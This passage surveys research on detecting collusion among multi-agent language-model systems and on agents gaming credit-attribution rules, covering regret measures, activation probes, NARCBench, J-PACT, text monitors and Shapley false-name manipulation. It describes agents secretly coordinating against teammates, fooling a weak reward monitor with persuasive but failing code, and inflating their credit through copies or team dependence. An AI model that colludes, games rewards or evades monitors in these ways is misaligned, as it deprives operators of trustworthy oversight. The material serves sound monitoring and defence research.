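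Suppose agents J and K are suspected of colluding against M and N. There are six tickets, two agents cannot usefully claim the same one, and two tickets are still unclaimed at the end.

| Agent | Reward obtained | Best reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| K | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| M | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| N | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The mean regret is 0.5 for J and K and 4 for M and N, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. The team earned 28, and the best joint assignment would have earned 36, so the team's regret is 8. The individual regrets add up to 9, which is more than the team's regret, because K and N would each have gained from the same free ticket.

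J and K may choose better than M and N, so an advantage of 3.5 does not by itself show collusion. The operator also needs to know their advantage in runs where they had no private channel. If it was 3 in those runs, the channel accounts for only 0.5.

The measure can also miss collusion, because it compares each agent's choice with what was still available given what the others did. If J and K had agreed to take the two best tickets and left M and N nothing better than what they got, M and N would have no regret. The measure works best when a coalition leads others away from good choices that remain open, for instance by telling them that an available ticket is taken.

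### Nineteen models with a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues used this measure to test whether agents with ordinary instructions would collude when given the opportunity. They picked two agents at random and gave them a channel that the others could not read, without suggesting a use for it. For comparison, they ran the same tasks with only a public channel. In a further condition, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

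| Change from runs without the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructed to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 57.9% (11 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |
| Models in which the judge's score rose by at least one point | 10.5% (2 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |

The 57.9% (11 of 19 models) counts any rise in the pair's advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half of the models, and it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The test therefore gives no good evidence that models in general used the channel to help themselves at the others' expense.

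GPT-4.1-mini may have done so. The researchers ran it on 50 versions of the task instead of 10, and its pair's advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They present this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the large rise it had already shown.

The evidence from messages is statistically stronger. The judge's score rose by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Whether the messages were collusive is less clear. In a published example from a pair with ordinary instructions, one agent explains which task it wants, suggests that its partner take another, and proposes avoiding duplicates, as a good teammate would. On the judge's simplest scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point may reflect little more than two agents planning together in private.

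Three people rated 36 transcripts, and the judge's ratings agreed with the other raters' about as well as an individual person's did. Its rankings correlated with the raters' median at 0.67 on the simplest scale, but at 0.37 and 0.42 on the two scales for attempts to influence other agents.

### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude in their messages but then mostly choose ordinary actions. A pair of Kimi-K2 agents did this in the ticket exercise. The researchers suspected that other agents had taken the good tickets first, so they let the pair choose first. This made little difference, and the pair did not take the better choices open to it.

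An operator who reads only messages would count this pair as a success for the monitor, although the pair gained almost nothing. Looking only at outcomes would miss the plan, which might work with a more capable model. Sometimes a pair gains an advantage while its messages look innocent, which could be due to concealed collusion, luck or better planning.

In the ticket exercise, a coalition of two agents gained a larger advantage when told to maximise their joint reward than when told to deceive and manipulate the other agents.

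### Who controls the resources

In the hospital exercise, a coalition's power depended heavily on which agents belonged to it. One agent, the provisioner, can move scarce supplies between hospitals, while each department controls only its own queue. The researchers instructed some coalitions to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. Those that included the provisioner had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for coalitions of departments alone.

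Coalitions with a provisioner left the team's overall regret at its usual 0.04 to 0.09, so an operator who watched only that figure would have noticed nothing. When the researchers told coalitions to damage the overall result even at their own expense, those with the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3. An operator with limited time for audits should therefore start with agents that control something the others need.

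Two countermeasures worked in small tests. In one, a language model read the private channel and posted any sign of a side agreement on the public one. Over 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, this cut the coalition's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But the researchers told the model to flag any private agreement about who does which task, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would also flag honest planning. The test did not measure how often. In the other test, agents could see a reliable record of a colleague's availability, and the number that believed a false claim about that colleague fell from 8 of 40 to none.

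### What the Colosseum tests leave open

The researchers knew which agents to suspect because they had chosen the pair themselves. An operator usually has to search among the possible pairs, and a team of six has 15. The pair with the largest advantage will nearly always look suspicious when compared with an average pair, so the fair comparison is with the largest advantage of any pair in honest runs.

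The private channel gave the two agents more room to communicate as well as secrecy. Two agents that exchange extra messages may coordinate better even if everybody can read them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the two effects. An operator could separate them by adding a condition in which the rest of the team can read the pair's extra channel.

The exercises are also much simpler than most real work. Each agent chose from known options with known rewards, and most teams consisted of copies of one model. In a software project, nobody can calculate what C would have earned by writing a different program, so the operator would have to estimate regret from reruns.

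### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for collusion in agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Developers collect activations from agents labelled as colluding or honest and find the direction, d, that best separates the two groups. A new agent's score is how far its activations, z(i), lie along that direction:

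s(i) = z(i) · d

Rose and colleagues created NARCBench, a benchmark to test whether a probe trained in one setting works in others. Half of the runs in each part of the benchmark involve collusion.

| Part | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Four agents discuss a decision and vote; two may try to steer the result | 100 |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, including code review, stock promotion and news framing | 72 |
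| Stego | A card game in which one agent may secretly pass information to another | 40 |

The researchers trained the probe on Core and applied it unchanged to the other two parts. They tried five ways of combining the agents' scores into one score for the whole run. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the first method gives 2.0 and the second gives 1.7. If the group is discussing a fraud case and everyone's score rises, to 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the first method still gives 2.0 but the second gives only 0.2. Comparing agents with one another can prevent some false alarms, although this version assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude.

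The results are usually reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In tests on four open models, the best method for each model reached 1.00 on Core and 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego. Scores on Transfer were lower and varied by method.

An operator also needs to know how much collusion a monitor catches when false alarms are rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of the collusion on Transfer and all of it on Stego. Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so the 1% limit allows no false alarms there. A monitor that raises none in 36 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 8%.

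In all these runs, the researchers had told the colluding agents to collude, so Rose and colleagues also tried a task without such instructions. Two agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73 on these rounds, and three were no better than chance.

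The 229 rounds probably did not all involve collusion. Rose and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the agents acted deliberately or just judged badly. They also counted rounds in which only one agent approved unverified work, although their definition of collusion requires at least two agents. Inaccurate labels may therefore partly explain the weak result.

### Finding the pair without labels

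A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which an operator won't have for a new scheme. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) presents J-PACT, a method that needs no labelled examples. It looks for two agents whose internal activity is more similar to each other's than to the rest of the team's.

The method first translates each agent's activations into a short weighted list of words that the model is disposed to say at that point, whether or not it says them. For each word c, it then measures how strongly agents i and j share it. If the word makes up a fraction z(i,c) of agent i's list, the shared strength is

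g(i,j,c) = √( z(i,c) × z(j,c) )

The method takes the strength with which agents i and j share a word, subtracts the average strength with which they share it with the other agents, and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose "mislead" makes up 4% of one agent's list and 9% of another's. They share it with strength √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. If they share it with the other agents at an average strength of 0.01, the difference is 0.05. A word that the task puts in every agent's list mostly cancels out. The pair's score is the average of these differences over words, model layers and conversation rounds, and the run's score is its highest pair score.

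The table compares J-PACT with NARCBench's trained probes and with a simple score based on 18 suspicious words. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four models.

| Method | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| List of suspicious words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

J-PACT did well without labels on Core and Stego but no better than chance on Transfer. It assumes that all the agents run on the same model and have the same role, so that honest pairs have nothing special in common. In Transfer, agents have different roles, and two honest reviewers share ideas about reviewing that a developer doesn't. Transfer also had only one observation per agent, and J-PACT improves with more. On Core, its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. J-PACT suits a panel of similar reviewers better than a pipeline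 of a planner, a coder and a reviewer, because the roles in the pipeline differ.

J-PACT also narrows down which agents are colluding. In 99% of the Core runs that it correctly flagged, its highest-scoring pair was either the colluding pair or the other two agents. Guessing would achieve this 33% of the time, because there are three ways to split four agents into two pairs. After an alarm, the operator knows how the team splits into pairs but not which pair is colluding.

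Molinari and Bettineschi also looked at which words the colluders had in common. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had at least one word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their list, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the words from those that were unusually common in the colluders' lists.

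### An instruction or a decision?

The colluders in NARCBench also differ from the honest agents in that their prompts contain an instruction to collude. A probe could get a nearly perfect score by recognising that instruction, without detecting anything about what the agent decided to do. This is the main objection in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026).

One test of collusion detectors added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. The refusers' prompts contained one extra sentence, which said they had decided not to go along. A probe trained with NARCBench's method had an AUROC of 0.46 for telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than chance. The test also included a rebuilt version of AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers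 and 76% of agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, but only 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

Including refusers and honest coordinators in the training data seemed to solve the problem. The new probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman then removed the private instructions and messages from the prompts and had the model process the same public replies again. They also trained a "decision probe" on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude. The table compares the two probes.

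| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with private text removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against those that refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The first probe lost most of its success when the private text was removed, so it had mainly been detecting the instruction or the refusal sentence. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe had not been trained on prompts without that text. But the probe also flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders received the instruction and then neither agreed to the plan in private nor voted for it, which supports the first explanation.

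The decision probe shows that activations contain some information about an agent's choice, but it is not yet a good monitor. The 45% figure comes from the best of several versions, and the probe's most common serious mistake is flagging honest agents that agree on something in private. Training it on more examples did not help.

Timing can also inflate a monitor's score. If researchers count a run as collusive only when the colluders vote for their chosen option, and then score the monitor after the vote, the monitor can identify collusive runs from the votes alone. A rule that flags any vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Language models that read the conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A monitor that works only after the vote can help an investigation, but it can't stop the decision.

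Mohsin and Rahman also criticize claims that probes beat monitors that read text. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. They built a text monitor that was given every agent's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts with 1% false alarms. The public conversation contained too little evidence, so a probe's large lead doesn't show that text monitors are poor at analyzing text.

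The same doubts apply to J-PACT, because the two colluders in a NARCBench run share an instruction as well as a plan. Mohsin and Rahman's method could identify every member of a coalition before the vote, but they attribute this mostly to detecting which agents had received the instruction. Molinari and Bettineschi compared colluders with agents that had honest instructions, so their results don't show whether J-PACT would also flag two agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

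Recognising an instruction can still be useful if the operator doesn't know it is there, for instance because an outsider planted it. Probes can also respond to a goal that isn't in the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on the replies of earlier colluders, so that they pursued the colluders' option without being instructed to. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it flagged every run with agents trained on colluders' replies, but also 21% of the runs with agents trained on honest replies. The decision probe gave no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with agents trained on colluders' replies.

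Some evidence suggests that models use what the probe detects. When the researchers erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26% of attempts, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents having a collusive goal that the agent hasn't rejected, which is close to intent but is not a decision to act.

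### Weighing outcomes, messages and internal activity

Each source of evidence needs different access and goes wrong in its own way.

| Evidence | Access needed | Likely false alarms | What it leaves open about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Each agent's choices, a clear objective, and honest runs for comparison | Copies with the same blind spot; lucky pairs | Whether the agents aimed at the result |
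| Messages | Every channel, including private ones | Honest private planning; plans that nobody carries out | Whether the agents would act on what they wrote |
| Internal activity | Activations from every agent, and honest runs to set the threshold | Agents that refused an instruction; honest coordinators | Whether an agent decided to act or only received an instruction |

The choice of detection method often depends on what the operator can access. An operator who rents a closed model from its developer can't see the model's activations, so probes can't be used unless the developer runs them. The operator can usually see outcomes, but these are useful only if the operator has stated the objective clearly enough to measure departures from it.

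False alarms matter more than the high AUROCs suggest, because collusion is probably rare in most systems. Suppose agents collude in 10 of 10,000 runs. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 honest runs. If it catches 86% of collusion, about nine of its 109 alarms will be real. If it catches 45%, four or five of about 104 will be real. The false-alarm rate can also change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review without resetting its threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from a nominal 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other.

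Combining two monitors helps if they make different mistakes. If a second monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, independently of the first, it will flag only about five of every 100 false alarms from the first. But a probe and a monitor that reads private messages can both mistake honest coordination for collusion, so they may flag many of the same innocent runs. Pairing either one with a measure based on outcomes works better, because honest coordination usually doesn't make the team's result worse.

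Reruns give the operator the most direct evidence about cause. If R starts catching C's faults when the operator removes C's messages, the messages were affecting R's reviews. The operator can then make other changes, for example to which of C's programs contain faults, or give R a different coder's work under C's name. If R approves whatever appears under C's name, it is responding to the name rather than the code. That would be strong evidence of favouritism, but R may have learned to trust C from a long record of good work.

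The operator does not need to determine intent before acting. Sending C's programs to a reviewer that runs on a different model and has no private channel to C would protect users from both collusion and a shared blind spot.

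## When agents can game the attribution method

The credit scores for P, C and R assume that the three agents work the same way no matter how the operator scores them. A strategic agent changes its behaviour in response to how it is measured or rewarded, and can raise its score without doing better work.

### How an agent becomes strategic

Developers may train an agent on its score. An operator may keep or copy the agents that score highest, or pay owners according to their agents' scores. An owner who reads the payment rule can deliberately game it, for instance by registering one searcher under two names, even if the model behind both names has no information about the scheme.

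Training and selection can produce the same behaviour without anybody planning it. Suppose some orchestrators happen to start a useless helper on every task, and the operator adds each helper's credit to the score of the orchestrator that created it. Those orchestrators will score higher. If the operator copies the top scorers, useless helpers will become common.

The operator can tell a deliberate response from a habit by changing the credit rule and announcing the change. If an orchestrator stops creating helpers once they no longer earn credit, it was responding to the rule; if it continues, it probably learned the habit in training. The remedy depends on which it is, because hiding scores from agents makes deliberate gaming harder but has no effect on selection, which doesn't require agents to see their scores.

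*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Andrew Park, shows how training can reward the wrong thing. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to solve coding problems. A weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, read their discussion and code and set the reward, but never saw the tests. Park ran the tests separately and kept the results out of training. The table shows averages over five training runs on problems the agents had not seen.

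| What each agent was rewarded with | Monitor's score | Tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The monitor's grade for that agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| The change in the team's score when that agent's part is redrawn | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Although nobody told the agents to fool the monitor, it gave a score of 0.8 to one program that failed every test, and its assessment credited the team with improving the code through discussion. Training agents on such scores favours discussions that look thorough, even when the code doesn't work.

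The counterfactual reward in the last row did much better, but it is not obvious why. This reward also comes from the monitor's score, so an agent could raise it by writing something persuasive. Park tested only one pair of models on one kind of task, so the result needs repeating before an operator relies on it.

### One agent under several names

Suppose a team has two searchers, either of which can find everything the task needs. The team scores 60 with one or both, and each searcher has a Shapley value of 30. The first searcher's owner then registers copies of it under extra names, but the team still scores 60.

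| Names the first searcher uses | Its Shapley total | Second searcher's Shapley value | Its Banzhaf total | Second searcher's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The Shapley value splits the 60 points equally among the names. If the first searcher uses k names, it gets 60k/(k + 1) points, so with enough copies it would get nearly all 60. All of its gain comes out of the second searcher's share, even though the second searcher's work has not changed.

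Much of the research on this problem concerns markets for data used to train prediction models. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data who split revenue by Shapley value. One seller can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by selling a second copy. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents because the Shapley value depends only on the coalition scores.

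*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Shapley value is open to this manipulation in games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less to a larger coalition. The Banzhaf value does better because it satisfies 2-efficiency, meaning that when two players merge, the merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values. In the running example, P and C have Banzhaf values of 12.5 and 62.5, which total 75. If they registered as a single agent, it would add 70 alone and 80 to R, which also averages 75. Their Shapley values total only 73.33, so under Shapley credit they would gain 1.67 points by posing as one agent. *Collusion Properties of Values* (1994), by the economist Hans Haller, examines agreements of this kind, in which one player acts for another.

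An operator should not rely on the Banzhaf value alone. Scaling the values up to divide exactly 60 points gives the Shapley figures again, 40 for two names and 45 for three. Two-efficiency also covers only splits into two names. If an agent that earns 60 points by itself spreads its work over three names so that any two can do the job, each name has a Banzhaf value of 30, and the owner's total rises from 60 to 90.

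An owner can also divide an agent's work instead of copying it. Suppose a task is worth 60 points and needs both A and B, so each has a Shapley value of 30. If A's owner divides A's job between two agents, the task needs all three agents, each gets 20, and A's owner gets 40 in total. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use this kind of example to prove that no rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining by using false names. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) notes that the function giving each coalition's worth does not contain enough information to analyse the problem. The operator also needs to know what each owner could have registered.

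### Hidden skills

Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005) list three ways to manipulate a division of credit when anyone can join anonymously: one agent can use several names, several agents can share one name, and an agent can hide some of its skills. To address the first two, Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, have the operator calculate a value for each skill and credit each agent for the skills it supplies, so it makes no difference how an owner distributes them among names.

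But an agent can still gain by hiding a skill. Suppose a task requires coding and either web search or database look-up. One agent can code, and the other can do both kinds of look-up. The Shapley values are 2/3 for coding and 1/6 for each kind of look-up, so the second agent gets 1/3. If it reveals only web search, coding and search are equally necessary, so it gets 1/2. The operator then pays the second agent more and loses the backup look-up method.

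Ohta and colleagues remove this incentive by fixing the proportions in advance, using the Shapley values for the complete list of possible skills. Here those proportions are 4 to 1 to 1. If the second agent hides its database skill, the payment is divided 4 to 1 and the agent gets 1/5, less than the 1/3 it would get by being honest. The drawback is that a skill may earn something in a team where it is useless. They prove that no rule can at once divide the whole output, pay nothing for skills that add nothing to the present team, and never reward hiding.

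The method assumes that agents with different names can't offer the same skill. It therefore doesn't consider copying, where someone runs the same agent under several names, which is the easiest manipulation for anyone who runs AI agents.

### Limiting what a copy can earn

The simplest defence is to deduct points for each extra name. In the example of the two searchers, the second name brings in 10 points, the third 5 and the fourth 3. A deduction of 6 points would leave the second name worth adding but not the third. A deduction above 10 would stop copying altogether, but it would also discourage honest small contributions, since R's whole Shapley value in the original team is only 6.67.

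Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce the credit for any item that resembles others. They multiply each Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the item's total similarity to all other items and λ sets how harsh the penalty is. With λ = 1, two identical searchers each start with 30/e ≈ 11 points. If the first adds a copy of itself under another name, each of the three names gets 20/e² ≈ 2.7, so copying cuts the first searcher's total from 11 to 5.4.

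The side effects are serious, though. The two honest searchers receive only 22 of the 60 points even before anyone copies anything, and the second searcher then loses three quarters of its points because of somebody else's copy. An owner could use copies to hurt a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some loss is inevitable, since no rule can both distribute the whole payment and protect against copying when sellers are anonymous.

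Burnat and Davidson group similar items and calculate one Shapley value per group. They tested this with eight simulated data providers, one of which cheated. When the cheat submitted duplicates under several names, it received 1.74 times the credit it would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. When it instead divided its data among three names without duplicating any, it received 1.60 times its honest credit, and grouping by similarity left this at 1.61. Only a version given the owner of each name reduced it to 1.00. An operator can therefore find copies by comparing outputs, but needs proof of identity to detect an owner who has divided the work among several names.

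Grouping can also backfire when the software wrongly merges honest providers with the cheat. If it then splits each group's credit equally among the names in it, the cheat's extra names give it a larger share of the honest providers' credit. With a 40% chance of a wrong merge between items, the cheat got 2.46 times the credit it would have received honestly, more than it got with no defence. The right similarity threshold varies by material. A strict threshold worked on images but failed on text, where the software scored near-duplicates as less similar. Grouping is also harder in teams of AI agents, because honest copies of one model often produce similar work.

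### Making the team depend on you

P can earn more credit without improving anything if its teammates become worse at working without it. Suppose P starts keeping the team's shared notes in its own format. C and R can still manage when P supplies a plan, so the full team still scores 80. When P is absent, they misread the notes and their score falls from 60 to 40. The other coalition scores stay the same.

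P's LOO value doubles from 20 to 40. Its Shapley value rises from 11.67 to 18.33, because P joins last in two of the six orders and now adds 20 more points in each. C's Shapley value falls to 58.33 and R's to 3.33, although both do the same work as before.

Difference rewards prevent this only if an agent can't affect the score subtracted from the team's. P's format breaks that condition because it stays in the shared files after P has gone, so P's earlier actions still affect the score meant to show how the team does without P.

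The operator can prevent this by saving a copy of the shared files before P joins and measuring how well C and R do from that copy. They score 60 and the full team scores 80, so P's credit is 20, whatever format it uses later. If a new format raises the full team's score to 90, P's credit rises to 30, so P still has a reason to make real improvements. An operator who would otherwise use a different planner can test that planner from the same saved copy.

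The operator should also run C and R from the current files. They score 60 from the saved copy and 40 from the current files, and the gap measures how dependent the team has become on P. It does not show that P intended this, since ordinary design decisions often leave a team relying on whoever made them. The saved comparison also goes out of date. If the operator upgrades C's model, C and R might score 70 without P, and a credit of 20 would then be too high. The operator would have to measure again, still from the saved files.

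### Paying for effort or dividing the output

Suppose P could check its plans more carefully, raising the full team's score from 80 to 86 at a cost to P's owner of 3 points. The extra work is worth doing because the team gains twice what it costs. If the operator pays LOO values, P's pay rises by 6 and its owner will agree to the work. If the operator pays Shapley values, P's pay rises by only 2, because P completes the team in a third of the orders, and its owner will refuse.

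LOO rewards give agents the right incentive but don't add up to the team's output. The operator would have to give P, C and R 110 points for the 80 they produced, and would give the two interchangeable searchers nothing for their 60.

The operator could subtract 10 points from each of P, C and R, which would bring the total down to 80 without changing their incentives. But if P then raises the team's score to 86, all three payments rise by 6, because each agent's LOO value includes the full team's score. The total becomes 98, which is 12 more than the team produced. As Holmström's theorem suggests, someone outside the team has to cover the difference, unless the payments are only training rewards. An operator with no outside money has to choose between strong incentives and payments that add up to exactly the team's score.

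### Blame that rises with better performance

The same conflict affects blame. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) define a team's total blame as the gap between the best score it could have reached and its actual score. Under the Shapley value, an agent that improves the team's score can end up with more blame, even if everyone else behaves as before.

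An invented example shows how. The best possible score is 100, and C is careless. R can review in two ways.

| R's method | Score with C as it is | Score if C worked as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Look for errors of logic | 50 | 90 |
| Look for crashes | 60 | 70 |

Looking for crashes is the best R can do with a careless coder. For two agents, R's Shapley blame is the average of how much R could add by changing its own method now and how much it could add after C had improved. When R looks for errors of logic, both numbers are 10, so its blame is 10. When R looks for crashes, they are 0 and 30, so its blame is 15. By switching to crashes, R has raised the team's score from 50 to 60 but received more blame, because the new method would work less well than the old one with a better coder.

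Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated one agent steering through a grid while a second could override its moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned using a prediction of how the first would behave. The pair did best when that prediction was accurate, but an accurate prediction did not minimize the second agent's blame under either the Shapley or the Banzhaf value. An agent trained to avoid blame could therefore learn to intervene in ways that make the pair perform worse.

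Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone avoids this problem, but the total blame can be larger or smaller than the team's actual shortfall. In a second simulation, four agents all make the wrong choice. If any one of them could have fixed the outcome alone, each is blamed for the whole shortfall, so the total is four times too large. If at least two had to change together, no agent is blamed, because none could have improved the outcome alone.

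Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can at once distribute the whole shortfall in the score, treat equivalent agents equally, assign no blame to agents that made no difference, and never punish an improvement. Their compromise, average participation, calculates how much every possible group of agents could have improved the score, divides each group's figure equally among the members who matter, and averages over all the groups. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall but can fall well below it. In the simulation with four agents, the method assigns the full shortfall when one agent could have fixed the problem, 73% when it took two, 33% when it took three and 7% when it took all four. Even this method protects an agent from being punished for improving only if the improvement doesn't change which agents matter to the outcome.

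An operator who wants to improve an agent should therefore avoid training it on Shapley blame. The Shapley value is safer for explaining a failure after the fact, when no agent can respond to the figures.

### Tests with language models

Few experiments have tested credit methods on language models that stand to gain from the outcome. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave agents conflicting rewards and had them negotiate how to share the proceeds. In the simplest test, one agent must give up 1 in reward to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents that could not negotiate failed because neither would pull the lever. With the full method, each agent estimated its contribution and proposed a payment, and the pair usually ended up close to the Shapley division, in which the agent that leaves gives the other 5.5 and both finish with 4.5.

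However, the formula in the paper calculates leave-one-out (LOO) values, not Shapley values, because it uses an agent's marginal contribution to the full team for every coalition and the weights add up to 1. In the lever game, each agent could claim all 9 available points, so the agents would have to negotiate how to split them.

Hua and colleagues also tried the method on ChatDev, a simulated software company. They compared each agent's reward with a benchmark range based on counts of code lines, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a simple health calculator, the programmer received 25% against a range of 31% to 47%, and the chief technology officer received 25% against 5% to 12%. This benchmark is easy to game, since a programmer could raise its count by writing longer code. The agents in these experiments had a reason to exaggerate their contributions, but the researchers neither told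 them to nor measured whether they did. The results therefore show that self-interested models can reach an agreement, but they do not show that the method withstands a model that lies.

Credibility scoring faces hostile agents more directly. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested teams of five small models in which three had instructions to insert subtle errors. After each question, GPT-4o mini scored the team's answer and estimated each agent's contribution. The system then updated each agent's credibility:

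new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 to 1, and η sets the speed of learning. A coordinator gives more weight to credible agents when it combines their answers. Teams of Qwen2.5 agents got 75.5% of school maths problems right with credibility scores and 65% without them. A plain majority vote did better on those problems, although most of the voters were hostile. This was because some hostile agents switched to the right answer during the discussion.

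The method depends on the judge's accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as the judge cut the Qwen teams' accuracy on the maths problems by 54%. On 50 coding problems, where GPT-4o mini often misjudged the programs, credibility scores did not help.

The hostile agents tried to spoil the answers but did not try to protect their credibility. Ebrahimi and colleagues hid the scores from them "to prevent strategic gaming". A patient adversary might behave well until an important question comes up. Suppose η is 0.1, and an agent starts with a credibility of 0.5 and contributes 20% of each of 20 good answers. Its credibility rises to 0.74. If it then contributes 60% of a disastrous answer, its credibility falls to 0.70, the level it had reached after 17 good answers. The update does not reflect how much damage a wrong answer does unless the operator builds that into the reward.

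A third approach lets agents judge each other. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models of different sizes each propose a plan for a task. Every model rates all the plans, including its own, from 0 to 5. The system adds a measure of how varied the plan's wording is, subtracts an estimated cost based on the model's price and the plan's length, and provisionally gives the task to the highest scorer. Cheaper models can then look at plans that won and lost earlier auctions and submit a better plan of their own.

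The auction selects agents by a score, and the agents learn from the results. It beat the largest model working alone by 3.5 percentage points on research tasks and 2.7 on coding, and cut the total cost by 35%. Access to past auctions accounted for about one point of each gain, so learning to win did not make the work worse. But these models had no stake in winning. A model that did have one could submit a very short plan to look cheap, or give its rivals scores of zero.

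Alazraki and colleagues also calculated each model's Shapley value. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest model's share of the credit fell from 65.8% to 30.4% when the other models could learn from past auctions, while the group's success rate rose from 24.1% to 26.1%. If the largest model's owner were rewarded according to that share, letting the others learn from the model's plans would reduce the owner's reward. The model would then have the same incentive as P, which earned more by leaving C and R with notes they couldn't use.

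None of these experiments included an agent trying to defeat the measure, so their success rates are weak evidence of how the methods would perform against an owner who had studied the rules.

### Random audits and several measures

Checking every task for copies and private formats would take too much work, but an operator can check some at random. Suppose an extra name earns its owner 10 points per task and the operator investigates 5% of tasks. If an investigation always finds the copy, the penalty has to exceed 200 points before copying loses points on average. If it finds the copy half the time, the penalty has to exceed 400. Penalties that large make false alarms very harmful, so the operator needs strong evidence before imposing one.

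During training, the threat of a penalty doesn't change a model's habits, and a penalty applied in only one run out of 20 gives a weak, noisy signal. Auditing a larger share of runs and imposing a smaller penalty may work better. Audited tasks also have to look like ordinary ones, or the agent may learn to behave well only when it recognises an audit.

Using several measures together helps because each manipulation affects them differently. The last column of the table shows leave-one-out (LOO) scores calculated from files saved before the agent joined.

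| Manipulation | LOO | Shapley | Banzhaf | LOO from saved files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A searcher adds a second name | 0 → 0 | 30 → 40 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| P introduces its own format | 20 → 40 | 11.67 → 18.33 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20 → 20 |

An operator who sees Shapley credit rise while the Banzhaf total stays the same should look for copies. If LOO rises when computed from the current files but not from the saved ones, the operator should look for something that has made the team more dependent on the agent. Neither manipulation changes LOO computed from the saved files, but that score would be a poor basis for pay because it gives both searchers zero credit.

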